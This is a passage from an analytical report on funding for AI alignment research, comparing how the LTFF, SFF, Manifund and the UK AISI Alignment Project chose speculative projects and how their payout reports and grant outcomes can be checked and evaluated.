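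SFF's figures are more surprising. Its Synthetic Mean Recommender funded only about a third of the projects on the list, but these included all seven in the narrow count. Those seven received nearly 10% of its budget, about twice their share of the whole round. Six of them also received money from both the Main Track and the Freedom Track, so at least two people valued each of them. None of their money depended on matching donations. An averaging process can evidently fund theoretical alignment research, at least when several evaluators know the field, as SFF's did.

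Borderline projects relied more on a few supporters. The Freedom Track supplied $1,002,000 of PIBBSS's $1,014,000 and $689,000 of the $706,000 for Alignment in Complex Systems. Neither project received anything from the Synthetic Mean. PIBBSS could collect $994,000 of its total only by raising money from other donors.

### What grant size explains

Speculative projects received larger grants than was typical at the LTFF and Manifund, but smaller ones at SFF. In the LTFF's table, the eight grants in the narrow count averaged about $69,000, compared with $38,000 for all 122, and none of the 35 grants below $10,000 qualified. On Manifund, the smallest qualifying grant was $10,000, while the median grant was about $6,000. At SFF, qualifying grants averaged about $238,000, compared with $390,000 overall.

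This pattern fits what theorists need, which is little computing but enough money to live on for six months or a year while they think. Small funders can afford to support them because a year of theory costs little. Funders mostly used the smallest grants, of a few thousand dollars, to pay for experiments on existing models or trips to conferences.

### Applicants, acquaintances and clear descriptions

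Which projects get funded may depend as much on who applies as on the funding mechanism. If few theorists post proposals on Manifund, its regrantors will fund few of them, whatever their tastes. Funding also depends partly on whom evaluators think to invite. According to Manifund, the regrantor Neel Nanda asked Forethought to apply before giving it $200,000.

All of the successful cases involved personal connections. Hubinger had mentored one of Timaeus's founders. Larsen asked several people he trusted about the acausal research and heard only praise. Ruthenis offered Wentworth as his reference, and his plan builds on Wentworth's theory. Wentworth and Lorell account for 29% of SFF's narrow total. In the LTFF's table, grants to Wentworth and the three for singular learning theory make up 65%. Most of the unconventional money thus went to a few schools of thought that evaluators already recognized.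 Few of the listed grants went to strangers with equally unusual ideas from outside those schools.

Evaluators and money also move between funding programs. Hubinger supported Wentworth as an LTFF manager and Timaeus as a Manifund regrantor. Larsen was a guest manager at the LTFF before he had a Manifund budget. *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, reports that the LTFF received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn through SFF. Because the funds share evaluators, a difference between their grant lists may only reflect who was serving at the time.

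Ideas that are easier to describe can probably raise more money. Timaeus had a question it could test in six months, had a mathematics professor on the team and promised to produce papers. Ruthenis had a multi-year plan with no agreed measure of progress. Timaeus raised $143,000 at the start and later received funding from Open Philanthropy, while Ruthenis raised $40,000 from one person. But they also asked for different amounts and knew different people, so this comparison can't show how much the description mattered.

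A fair test would be to send the same proposals, with names removed, to a committee and a group of independent regrantors with equal budgets. No funder appears to have tried this. Without such a test, the strongest evidence in these records is that ideas got money when someone with a budget or a vote understood the field or trusted the author.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's £27m Alignment Project is slower, larger and more centralized than any of these mechanisms. Its staff helped shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals. The 60 winning projects were at most 7.5% of the applications, whereas the LTFF had accepted 37.4% in the period covered by *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

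The program still chose some unusual ideas. Besides the Stanford training algorithm, UK AISI described a project in which economists study what an AI system should remember and what it should forget. Unlike people, AI systems can forget on command, which might offer new ways to shape their behavior. In another project, LawZero, a nonprofit founded by AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Its designers train the checker to act as little like an agent as possible.

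These ideas may be as strange as many in the narrow count. The applicants are very different, though. The economists lead their field at Yale and MIT, and Bengio is among the best-known scientists in AI. An institution that judges "team capability" can accept an odd idea from people like these without taking much of a risk on the people. It would have a harder time with Ruthenis, who works alone and whose main reference is another independent researcher. (UK AISI picked these examples to show the program's range, so they may not represent all 60 projects.)

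The comparison suggests that small funders differ from large, slow programs mainly in whom they will fund. The large programs can also fund strange ideas, provided established people propose them.

### Ideas that nobody funded

A list of grants leaves out rejected proposals, so it can't show whether a fund favored unconventional ideas or avoided them. About 7% of the LTFF's grants were speculative on the narrow count. If the fund accepted 37% of all applications in the same period and 5% of applications were speculative, it accepted about half of the speculative ones, which would mean it preferred them. If 20% were speculative, it accepted only about one in eight of them.

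Funders may keep rejections private because publishing them could embarrass applicants, make other donors wary, or reveal confidential or dangerous details in some proposals. Manifund is a partial exception, since anyone can read proposals on its site that never found a backer, including early ones like Ruthenis's. But visitors usually can't tell whether regrantors read and rejected a proposal or never read it.

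Even the list of successful applicants is incomplete, because thirteen people who received a total of $529,819 from the LTFF in this period asked it not to report their grants. The share of the fund's dollars that went to speculative work, narrowly defined, would be 11% if none of that money went to such work and 21% if all of it did.

The largest gap in the record may be the ideas that never became applications, because someone who expects every funder to say no has little reason to spend a week writing a proposal. Ruthenis kept going although he thought only one fund would pay him, but nobody knows how many others in his position took a job instead.

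## Reading a payout report

A payout report is a fund's published account of the grants it made in a period. It is often an outside donor's main evidence of how the fund spends its money. A careful reader first identifies the dates covered and counts the applications, grants and dollars. The reader then adds up the listed grants, compares the sum with the stated totals and measures what the fund withheld. The explanations are worth reading only after these checks, when the reader can ask how the fund chose which grants to explain and separate the reasons for each grant from its results.

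The Long-Term Future Fund's last long report is good to practice on because readers can check its totals against its list of grants.

### The dates

*May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) covers eleven months of grants. The copy on the fund's website gives a "payout date" of April 1, 2024, but the managers made awards throughout the period. The report was published after that date, since it mentions Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration that Anthropic released in late May 2024. Readers therefore got it at least seven weeks after the period ended, and about a year or more after the earliest grants.

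The delay matters because the fund's bar for funding changed in the meantime. The bar peaked around September 2023, then fell back to roughly its level of early 2023. Donors reading the report therefore saw grants chosen under a stricter bar than the fund was using when it asked for their money.

The list also includes eleven grants, totaling $501,857, that are dated April 2024, after the period ends. Combining this list with a later one could count them twice.

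### Applications, grants and dollars

| Stage | Number | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Applications received | 825 | — |
| Rejected at first sight ("desk rejections") | 153 | — |
| Approved | 159 | $6,290,550 |
| Paid | 141 | $5,363,105 |

The acceptance rate depends on which applications count:

159 / 825 = 19.3%, or 159 / 672 = 23.7% without the desk rejections

For the sixteen months before, Bergal and colleagues reported rates of 37.4% and 50.0% on the two measures. The rate roughly halved on both, but comparing the old 50.0% with the new 19.3% mixes the measures and makes the drop look much larger.

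The rate should also come from the same period as the grants. Using the earlier 37.4% with this period's grants would roughly double any estimate of how often the fund accepted a particular kind of proposal, such as speculative research.

Eighteen approved grants, together worth $927,445 if the other grants were paid in full, are missing from the paid total. Zhang gave no reason. Some recipients may have been waiting for their money, and others may have withdrawn or found another funder.

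The mean grant was $5,363,105 / 141, or about $38,000. Calculating the median requires individual amounts, which the list gives for 129 grants, 122 in a table and seven in longer write-ups. Their median is $30,000, which is a better guide to what a typical recipient got. The three largest grants, of $275,000, $272,800 and $200,000, make up 15% of the listed money and raise the mean.

### What the fund withheld

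Adding the thirteen unreported grants to the list gives a check on the totals.

| | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Listed with an amount | 129 | $4,989,492 |
| Left out at the grantee's request | 13 | $529,819 |
| Sum | 142 | $5,519,311 |
| Stated as paid | 141 | $5,363,105 |

The count is off by one and the dollar total by 3%. The write-ups and the table each list a $40,000 grant to Logan Smith, but with different purposes. If both entries describe one grant, the count matches. The remaining dollar difference could arise if the list shows approved sums and the fund paid some people less.

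The figures for anonymized grants are harder to reconcile. Zhang and colleagues reported $790,251 for 25 grantees, but the 25 anonymous entries in the list add up to $1,008,613, which is 28% more. The reason is unclear. Depending on which total is right, the fund withheld the grantees' names for 15% to 19% of the dollars it paid. It left another 10% out of the report entirely, compared with 12% in the previous report.

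The largest grant on the list, $275,000 for an interpretability research platform, went to an anonymous recipient. Donors can see what the grant was for, but they can't check whether the recipient had ties to a manager or ever built the platform.

Withheld grants are also unlikely to be a random sample. A reader of Zhang and colleagues asked why so few grants concerned policy. Someone from the fund answered that few people applied for policy grants, and that the fund's association with effective altruism made it hard to publicize the ones it did make. The public list therefore probably understates the fund's policy work.

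### Which grants got an explanation

Zhang wrote at length about seven grants, 5% of those paid. He chose them because he found them interesting and they showed the range of the fund's work, and he warned that they were probably unlike its average grant and certainly unlike its marginal one. The median grant among the seven was $40,000, and none of them was one of the eight speculative grants.

For the other grants, the table gives a sentence or two of "grant purpose", which the applicants usually wrote. The entry for John Wentworth's $200,000 grant is one long sentence about what he planned to do. Readers can't tell from it why a manager found the plan convincing or whether anyone objected.

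Other copies of a report are also worth looking for, because their contents can differ. The version on the fund's website has only six write-ups and links to the grants database instead of including the table.

### Reasons and results

The seven write-ups mix what managers thought when they approved a grant with what happened afterwards. Putting the two in separate columns makes the decision easier to judge.

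| Grant | Case for it | Doubts | Results reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua Clymer, $1,500 for computing | A cheap test of an obvious difficulty: whether training on easy tasks carries over to hard ones | None given | Paper and benchmark; it mostly did not carry over |
| Gabriel Mukobi, $40,680 for tuition | More self-directed than the typical graduate of MATS | His research directions; the value of a master's degree | New papers, four offers from six doctoral programs, early graduation |
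| Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid, $40,000 to turn blog posts into academic papers | Good research that academics could criticize | Better control of models might speed up commercial AI | Two preprints, not yet in a journal or conference |
| Logan Smith, $40,000 for research tools | None separate from his results | Whether his team's results mattered as much as Anthropic's | Interpretable features in language models |
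| Alignment Ecosystem Development, $99,330 for websites | Useful and surprisingly popular | Too many projects, uneven quality | None for this grant |
| Robert Miles, $121,575 for videos | Accurate videos with 100,000 to 200,000 views each | Little new work in the past year | One long new video |
| Anonymous, $17,000 for biosecurity research | Rare mix of skills; two outside experts approved | Risk of harm; heavy reliance on those experts | None |

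Clymer's grant is the easiest to assess. The question was clear, the experiment was cheap, and either answer would have been useful, so the decision to fund it looks sensible regardless of the result. Smith's is the hardest, because the money was for tools but the praise is for something else. The write-up doesn't show what the manager who approved the grant expected.

Zhang wrote all seven accounts after the decisions and says he was the main evaluator for only one of them. The managers responsible reviewed his text, but people who already know that a project succeeded tend to remember their reasons as better than they were. A fund could avoid this bias by publishing notes written on the day of the vote.

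### Recommended, conditional and paid

The usual headline figure for the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 announcement, $34.33m, is a recommendation. The outside tally *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* describes the same sum as "allocated", although a large part of it depended on other donors.

| Status at the announcement | Amount |
|---|---|
| Already paid as speculation grants, within the recommendations | $6.15m |
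| Already paid as speculation grants, above the recommendations | $0.59m |
| Still to be paid, with no matching condition | $18.47m |
| Payable only if other donors give | $9.71m |
| Most that the round could pay | $34.92m |

If no other donor had given anything, the round would have paid about $25.2m. Tallinn could also drop a grant that proved too hard to arrange.

Two footnote marks in the list of grants show which sums to adjust. Parentheses mark a speculation grant. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for example, was recommended for $85,000 but keeps its speculation grant of $235,000. Seven such cases account for the whole $0.59m.

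Curly braces mark a matching pledge. The Flourishing Future Foundation's $300,000 consists of a $30,000 speculation grant and a $270,000 pledge, so 90% of it was conditional. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Flourishing Future Foundation (FFF)* lists the grant as $300,000 and mentions the pledge only in its notes.

Some pledges were much easier to collect than others, because each organization chose how much the fund would add to a donor's dollar. The outside money needed to claim a pledge in full is

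pledge / matching rate

The Flourishing Future Foundation chose a rate of 3, so it needed $90,000 from other donors. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose 0.25 for its $696,000 pledge, so it needed about $2.8m. Claiming all 29 pledges listed separately, worth $8.83m, would have required about $15.4m from other donors. The last deadlines passed on September 30, 2026. As of June, the announcement did not show which pledges had been collected, so a reader would have to ask the organizations.

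The list is complete, since its 88 sums add up to the full $34.33m, although SFF describes it as "most" of the recommendations. It includes much less about the reasons for the grants. SFF does not give the number of applications, and the stated purpose of nearly every grant is general support. An asterisk means that a Recommender publicly opposed the grant. Zig Zag Technology has one and Ovelle Bio has two, with no explanation of the objections.

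### Manifund's public pages

Manifund's page lists each grant's month, amount, project and regrantor. For the largest projects, it also includes regrantors' comments. Thomas Larsen gave half of the $80,000 for acausal research, and his comments explain why. The page has no comments from the two people who gave the other half, though they may have written some on the project's own page.

Naming the person who decided on a grant lets readers spot conflicts of interest. When Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone, for instance, she disclosed that her employer was working with it on new projects. Readers can also see that other donors brought Lightcone's total on the site to $238,000, including $135,000 from regrantors.

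The 146 entries for the 2025 cycle are payments, so they overstate the number of projects. For example, Joel Becker's support for Lyptus Research appears as two grants in the same month, of $100,000 and $50,000. Manifund rounds most of the amounts, so small sums won't add up exactly. Readers can't calculate an acceptance rate because the page doesn't show how many proposals a regrantor read.

### Counting the same dollar twice

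Funders often give to one another, and each then reports the money as its own. The amount that actually reaches projects is

total given by all the funders − what they gave to one another

In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), the managers said they had applied to SFF for $1m to $1.5m. By their next report, they had received $675,000 from Jaan Tallinn through SFF and made 18 new grants worth $982,469, according to Bergal and colleagues. Adding the two sums gives $1,657,469, which is 69% too high if all of Tallinn's money went into those 18 grants, because researchers and projects received only $982,469. If the managers kept some of his money for later, that part would be double counted in a later year's total.

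The same grant can also appear under two funds' names. ARM Fund's *Grants* listed past awards that its team had recommended at the Long-Term Future Fund, such as $200,000 for a research group at Cambridge. The page labeled them clearly, but someone copying the amounts into a spreadsheet could easily miss the labels.

Referrals can cause a similar mistake. Bergal and colleagues noted that the fund referred two grants worth $501,000 to other funders in the sixteen months to April 2023. These grants belong in the totals of the funders that paid them.

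A proposal may also count twice, once as an application to the LTFF and again as an application to Lightcone Commons. When the fund closed, its managers copied almost all of its applications, where they had permission, to the new platform, according to *Closing the LTFF*.

### Cross-checking in Trace

Trace is a public database that Manifund compiles from funders' own lists and other sources. Anyone can download it as a spreadsheet, and a table shows when Manifund last updated each source. Manifund last updated the EA Funds data on August 25, 2026.

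To check the Long-Term Future Fund's report, a reader can filter Trace for that fund and for May 2023 to March 2024. The total should be near $4.5m, the sum of the listed grants excluding April's. If it is closer to $5.4m, someone has probably filled in the withheld grants or counted others twice. A match would be only weak evidence that the report is right. It would mainly show that Trace copied its entries accurately from EA Funds, including any gaps.

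For funders that don't publish their donations, Manifund enters its best guess at the total, so a sum of reported grants should exclude these estimates. AI assigned most of the cause labels, and Manifund warns that these may be wrong. The labels are good enough for finding grants, but measuring support for a particular kind of research still requires reading the descriptions.

### Fewer explanations and longer gaps

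Three of the fund's reports are labeled May, July and December 2021, but those are not their publication dates. The July report was substantially delayed, and when it came out, the managers hoped to publish the next one, on grants through November, very soon. The July report contained many very detailed explanations, but in it the managers also announced that grantees could now choose whether to have a public report. The report after December's covered 327 grants over sixteen months, about 20 a month.

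Writing explanations of grants takes time away from evaluating applications. If each explanation took three hours, covering all 141 grants in the 2024 report would have taken 423 hours. At their 2023 pace, the fund's part-time managers could have evaluated between 80 and 260 applications in that time. Zhang explained that the Animal Welfare Fund's managers had put public reports aside to spend more time on evaluation, and that he was trying to revive the reports without taking up much of the managers' time.

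The volume of grants only partly explains why so few got a full account. The Long-Term Future Fund's pace fell to about 13 grants a month in the later period, and still only one grant in twenty got one. Some useful additions would have taken little work. *March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) breaks down spending by type of project for the EA Infrastructure Fund, which supports effective altruism groups. The Long-Term Future Fund's report has no such breakdown.

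It is unclear whether the fund published another narrative report for the 29 months between March 2024 and its closure. Its grants database lists some of the later awards but doesn't include the managers' reasoning. The Transformative AI Fund promised its first quarterly report by the end of 2026. It is also unclear whether that report has appeared, but in December 2026 the deadline had not yet passed.

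### Privacy and candor

Publishing grants helps other donors as well as critics. *We're building grantmaking.ai* complains that outsiders can't tell whether a project already has enough money or needs $30,000 to survive another quarter. Secret grants make this worse, since another funder may pay for the same work.

Secrecy is reasonable when a biosecurity researcher is studying a weakness that others could exploit, or when an applicant has personal reasons for privacy. But Zhang came to think that people were also requesting anonymity because a public funder can be a nuisance. He found each of these requests understandable but thought the practice was bad for the community as a whole. Another manager disagreed.

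In his own account of the anonymous biosecurity grant, he compromised by withholding the recipient's name and some details but giving the amount, the general purpose, the kinds of experts he had consulted and his worry that he had relied on them too much. Donors can assess much of the decision from this, so the recipient's privacy is a poor excuse for withholding all the reasoning.

Critics may also need anonymity. A senior researcher privately disputed Zhang's praise for Smith's team, and Zhang published the objection without naming the researcher. The critic had favored competing research at Anthropic, so a reader replied that Zhang should say so if the critic worked there. Zhang answered that the critic did not but declined to reveal more, which addressed the reader's main concern while keeping the critic anonymous.

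Complete openness also has drawbacks. Manifund describes itself as a platform where everything is public and sends sensitive proposals elsewhere, so its record has few gaps partly because it leaves out the difficult cases. The regrantors' visible comments on its largest projects are nearly all praise, which is unsurprising given that recipients can read them. A fund that wants to publish serious doubts may do better to report the vote split and the objections without naming the objectors.

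### What a report must contain

The checklist below covers what an outsider needs in order to assess a fund, and how far the three examples supply it.

| Requirement | Long-Term Future Fund, 2023–24 | SFF, 2025 | Manifund, 2025 cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period covered and date of each award | Yes, with some awards outside the period | Year of the round only | Month of each grant |
| Applications received, rejected and approved | Yes | No | No |
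| Approved, conditional and paid sums, kept separate | Approved and paid totals only | Yes, as of the announcement | One amount per grant |
| Every grant listed, with the number and value of any withheld | Yes, but the anonymous total doesn't add up | Yes | Yes |
| Who decided, and any conflicts of interest | Managers named as a group | Sums by track; nine of twelve Recommenders named | Regrantor named; some conflicts disclosed |
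| Reasons and doubts, recorded before the results | Seven grants, written up later | No | Comments on the largest projects |
| How the fund chose which grants to explain | Yes | No explanations | Largest projects first |
| Money received from or passed to other funders | Mentioned, mostly without amounts | Speculation grants and pledges shown | Total raised on the site, for the largest projects |
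| Results, including failures, kept apart from the reasons | Labeled for three grants | No | Not on the summary page |

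## Estimating what the grants achieved

Payout reports contain little about what happened after recipients got the money. Outsiders can look them up later, but few have tried. The first outsider to do so for the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was surprised that neither the fund nor any of its large donors had already done it.

### Looking up the early grantees

*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviews grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The April round paid $875,150 to 21 grantees (EA Funds, *April 2019*, 2019). Every recipient had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere searched for each one on Google and on two forums where people in the field publish, then judged how the project had turned out relative to what could have been expected. He skipped five grants, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest.

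| Outcome | Grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Sempere called this a success rate of 30% to 40%. Part of him found it disappointing, though he thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. The rate in his table is somewhat higher, with 11 of the 23 grants (48%) doing at least as well as expected. The six projects he could find little about received more money than any other group. If all six succeeded, the rate would be 74%. If the five grants he skipped are also counted, the rate could be anywhere from 39% to 79%.

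Missing information about a project is weak evidence that it failed. Sempere followed up on some of the projects that had no online trace and learned that several had produced work that was unpublished, hard to find or hard for an outsider to follow. Such work is probably common among theorists.

The ratings also depend on how much was expected of each grant. A community center in Moscow received $50,000 and stayed open, so its grant was rated as successful as expected, although Sempere thought the case for its impact was about as strong as it had been three years earlier. Robert Miles received $39,000 for his alignment videos, and his grant did better than expected. His videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made afterwards averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents a view, but nobody knew how many viewers had become researchers or donors.

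People who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better than those who hadn't. A fund could respond by waiting until applicants have proved themselves through unpaid work, but it would then lose everyone who can't afford to work for free.

Sempere did not look at rejected applicants, so his figures can't show whether the fund chose well or whether the projects would have happened anyway. He kept nearly all the individual ratings private because he thought that most grantees had taken reasonable risks and that a mistaken public verdict could hurt them.

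### Judging a fund by its procedures

In 2023, Giving What We Can instead asked whether the LTFF had good applicants, a sensible way of choosing among them and a use for more money. Its researchers answered yes to all three and recommended the fund, according to *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*. They criticized the fund's slow replies and its thin records of why it had made each grant. The researchers spent about ten working days on each organization they evaluated, much of it on planning and correspondence.

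The evaluators compared the LTFF with a fund run by Longview Philanthropy and found no justifiable reason to prefer either, so they split their own fund's money equally between the two. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview’s Emerging Challenges Fund*, explained that the comparison was hard because experts in the field often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm, and few projects give clear feedback on their effects. Longview's procedures had less room for improvement, but Townsend did not conclude that its grants were more cost-effective. The LTFF was more likely to fund projects that would otherwise have gone unfunded.

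Townsend also disclosed that Giving What We Can had started the Longview fund and written its public reports, and that both organizations belonged to the same charity, Effective Ventures. The LTFF belonged to it too.

The recommendation lasted less than three years. In 2026 Giving What We Can told donors that its conclusion does not apply to the Transformative AI Fund, which has new managers and a narrower remit. It considers the old managers' decision to leave about $1m to the new fund a good sign, and will probably evaluate the fund in early 2027. Longview is closing its fund as well. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Giving What We Can approached eight grantmakers as possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation, a fund for nuclear weapons policy. At the end of 2026, Giving What We Can therefore had no current recommendation for donors interested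 in AI.

### Manifund reviews its own regrants

Manifund has been unusually willing to discuss grants it had doubts about. In *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson picked three regrants he liked and three that seemed poorly suited to the program, and described his opinions as low-confidence.

| Regrant | Amount | Richardson's view |
|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,200 | First money for a new research agenda, guided by a regrantor's private knowledge |
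| ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology | $37,000 | Filled a gap; subscribers grew from 26,000 to 51,000 |
| A survey of AI safety research in 2024 | $9,000 | Quick money that drew in other donors |
| A benchmark by Epoch AI | $200,000 | Confidential, well-funded recipient, might speed up AI capabilities |
| AI Frontiers, a site for articles on AI | $250,000 | The regrantor led the organization that ran it |
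| SaferAI, which studies risk management | $100,000 | Growing fast under inexperienced leaders |

The three poor fits totaled almost three times as much money as the three favorites. All three poor fits were grants of at least $100,000 from one very busy person to an established organization. Austin Chen, who pointed this out, added that such grants can still be right.

None of the three had failed. Richardson was asking whether a regrantor was the best person to pay for them, not what the money had achieved. Dan Hendrycks, who had funded AI Frontiers, objected that the site was only a couple of weeks old. Adam Gleave still supported his grant to SaferAI. The closest thing to a disappointment was the research survey, which was on the list of favorites. It attracted about half as many votes from readers as the previous year's, and a polished edition for policymakers never appeared. Richardson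 decided that he would have endorsed the grant even if he had known this beforehand.

In 2026, Manifund published another list, which covered only its best regrants. It had asked the AI model Claude to rank past grants in hindsight, and six of the model's top eight made the list. They cost about $740,000, or 14% of the money regranted so far. Neither review describes a project whose idea turned out to be wrong, although a program that backs long shots should have produced failures among the other 86%.

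### How $143,000 became $7.6m

Manifund introduced its 2026 list by claiming that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program". Its main evidence is a calculation about Timaeus, which merged into Resolution before Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160m. In this calculation, Manifund treats donors as if they had bought shares in a startup.

About half of Resolution's founding team came from Timaeus and half from UK AISI. To be cautious, Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of the grant, then compares this with everything Timaeus raised in 2023:

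$160m × 0.20 = $32m

$32m / $599,700 ≈ 53

$143,000 × 53 ≈ $7.6m

The result is more than the $5.2m Manifund had spent on regranting in total, so Manifund concludes that this one project repaid the whole program.

The answer depends heavily on the 20%, which is a guess.

| Share credited to Timaeus | Return | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 133 times | $19.1m |
| 20% | 53 times | $7.6m |
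| 13.6% | 36 times | $5.2m |
| 10% | 27 times | $3.8m |
| 5% | 13 times | $1.9m |

If Timaeus deserves less than about 14% of the credit, the regrants do not repay the cost of the program. Its fair share could easily be higher or lower than that. Manifund acknowledges that Geoffrey Irving, who came from UK AISI, may deserve much of the credit, and Coefficient Giving may have been paying mainly for him.

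Manifund also assigns too small a share to later donors. It assumes that Timaeus sold the same fraction of itself every year. When a company raises money by issuing new shares, each sale shrinks the stakes of earlier investors. If Timaeus had sold a fifth of itself this way in 2024, 2025 and 2026, the regrantors would have kept 0.8³, or 51%, of their original stake, which would be worth $3.9m instead of $7.6m. Their stake would be worth more than $5.2m only if later donors received less than about 12% each year.

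One could instead give every dollar equal credit. Timaeus raised at least $4.1m before the merger, including $3.5m from Coefficient Giving in 2025, and the regrants were at most 3.5% of that. Their share of the $32m would then be about $1.1m. This gives the regrantors too little credit for taking a risk when the idea was untested, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the method.

The calculation also leaves out what would have happened without Manifund. Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have received its other money regardless. If "probably" means a chance above one half, the $7.6m falls to less than $3.8m, which is below the $5.2m. Timaeus's founder, Jesse Hoogland, gives the regrants more credit. He says they let the team start months earlier, and he is fairly sure that having public backers helped persuade SFF and others. Manifund argues that a few months could matter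 a lot if the leading AI company is only about three months ahead when it automates its own research. That may be the best argument for the grant, but it would need a separate estimate.

A larger problem is that $160m is the cost of Resolution's future research, whereas a startup's share price at least reflects what investors expect to get back. If Resolution spends all $160m and learns nothing useful, the field will have lost a great deal of money, but Manifund's formula will still give a 53-fold return. The formula would have given twice that return if Coefficient Giving had granted twice as much, even if all the money were wasted.

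By the same method, other funders' grants were worth even more. Manifund puts SFF's 2023 grant to Timaeus at $455,000, slightly more than SFF's Recommenders had announced. Multiplied by 53, that comes to about $24m, more than the entire $21.3m SFF round that included the grant. SFF paid later in the year than the regrantors but gets the same return per dollar, because Manifund treats all 2023 donations as one funding round. The formula therefore doesn't account for the speed for which Manifund praises its regrantors.

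Manifund picked its best case. By the logic of hits-based giving, that would not matter if the $7.6m were a sound measure of value and the other regrants did no serious harm. But it does matter for predicting future results, because someone had to fund Timaeus early, and those funders will look skilled even if they were partly lucky.

Measuring a grant's success by the grantee's later fundraising undervalues speculative work especially. John Wentworth's research has depended on the same small funders since 2019, so his early backers would show little return by this measure even if his theory is correct. Manifund advises donors to look for whoever has made the best returns, which gives regrantors who want to attract those donors an incentive to guess what Coefficient Giving will like next. In *some fun lessons i learned as a junior regrantor*, one regrantor resolved to ignore this incentive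 and put the health of the funding system ahead of the apparent return on their own grants.

### Why a few successes can't rank funds

Suppose 2% of a fund's grants lead to something important. The chance that 50 grants produce nothing important is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36%

A second fund with twice the success rate, 4%, would still have no successes in 50 grants 13% of the time. If both funds make 50 grants, the better one will have more successes only 61% of the time. They will tie 21% of the time, and the worse fund will be ahead 18% of the time.

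The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of grants each fund would need:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.04 × 0.96) / (0.04 − 0.02)² ≈ 1,140

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The LTFF made about 820 grants in nine years, and Manifund's regrantors had made 331 by July 2026. Neither has made enough grants for this test, even if someone could identify every success without error.

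More common outcomes need far fewer grants.

| Rates of the two funds | Grants needed from each |
|---|---|
| 2% and 4% | 1,140 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 |
| 40% and 60% | 95 |

An evaluator could therefore compare funds on something that happens often, such as whether a project answered the question it set out to answer, but a fund can do well on this measure by choosing easy questions. Comparing funds by their rare successes is even harder than counting those successes would suggest, because they vary enormously in value. One discovery may be worth more than all the others together, and no practical number of grants would show which fund was more likely to find it.

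### Writing predictions down

Evaluators can learn something from each grant if they record their predictions before it is paid. Before Timaeus's six-month test, for example, a regrantor could have written down the probability that the team would find the jumps it was looking for in each kind of model.

The Brier score is a simple way to grade such predictions. If *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the score is

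(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. Suppose three of ten projects succeed. An evaluator who gave each project a 70% chance would average 0.37, and one who gave each a 30% chance would average 0.21. An evaluator who gave the three successes 80% and the others 10% would average about 0.02. Donors want to know whether an evaluator can tell good projects from bad ones, and the third evaluator can. Ten predictions are too few to be sure, but evaluators can make several predictions about each grant, and can also make them about proposals they reject.

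Longview's staff sometimes record forecasts, but Townsend found that they check them only when renewing a grant. Successful projects are more likely to be renewed, so the checked forecasts will tend to look better than the rest. For one older grant, Longview had not fully assessed its predictions even in two follow-up documents. Townsend checked them against public information and found that the recipient had met or exceeded them.

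The LTFF's managers scored projects from −5 to +5, and those scores were something like predictions. EA Funds could check whether projects that averaged 4 did better than those that only just passed, but it doesn't appear to have published such a comparison.

### Following up a random sample

A fund can avoid reviewing only its favorite grants by choosing a sample at random. Fifty of Manifund's 331 regrants would be enough to estimate what share answered their question, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. If each follow-up took four hours, the review would take one person five weeks. Manifund should also check every grant above $100,000, since a random sample could miss most of the money.

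Sempere's experience suggests evaluators should contact recipients instead of relying on search engines. Funders could make this easier by asking recipients for a one-page report a year after the grant. They could publish the totals and keep individual ratings private, as Sempere did.

### Comparing winners with near misses

To learn what the money changed, even an evaluator with a random sample needs to compare grantees with similar people who did not get a grant. The best comparison group is applicants who narrowly missed getting one. Sabrina Howell used this method to study US energy companies. Researchers have also applied it to academic science, with mixed results.

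*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren, 2011) studied applicants to the US National Institutes of Health and found that a grant of roughly $1.7m led to only about one extra publication over the next five years. Rejected scientists seem often to have found money elsewhere. An independent alignment researcher has fewer alternatives, so a small grant might change more, but nobody has measured this.

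*The Matthew Effect in Science Funding* (2018), by Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt, compared young scientists in the Netherlands whose review scores fell just above and just below the cutoff for an early grant. Those just above it went on to raise more than twice as much money over eight years, partly because those who lost applied for fewer grants afterwards. Winning one grant helps a researcher win the next, which is another reason to distrust later fundraising as a measure of quality.

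*Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact* (Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang, 2019) found that applicants who narrowly missed funding were more likely to leave the US system than those who narrowly won it, but that those who stayed went on to outperform the narrow winners. An evaluator who followed only the people still working in alignment would therefore get a misleading answer.

The LTFF raised its funding bar in 2023 when it was short of money. Someone with access to its application scores could use this change to estimate what grants achieved, by finding applicants who scored about the same before and after it and asking both groups what they did next. Other funders were also short of money after FTX collapsed, so the effect of a grant might look larger than in a normal year.

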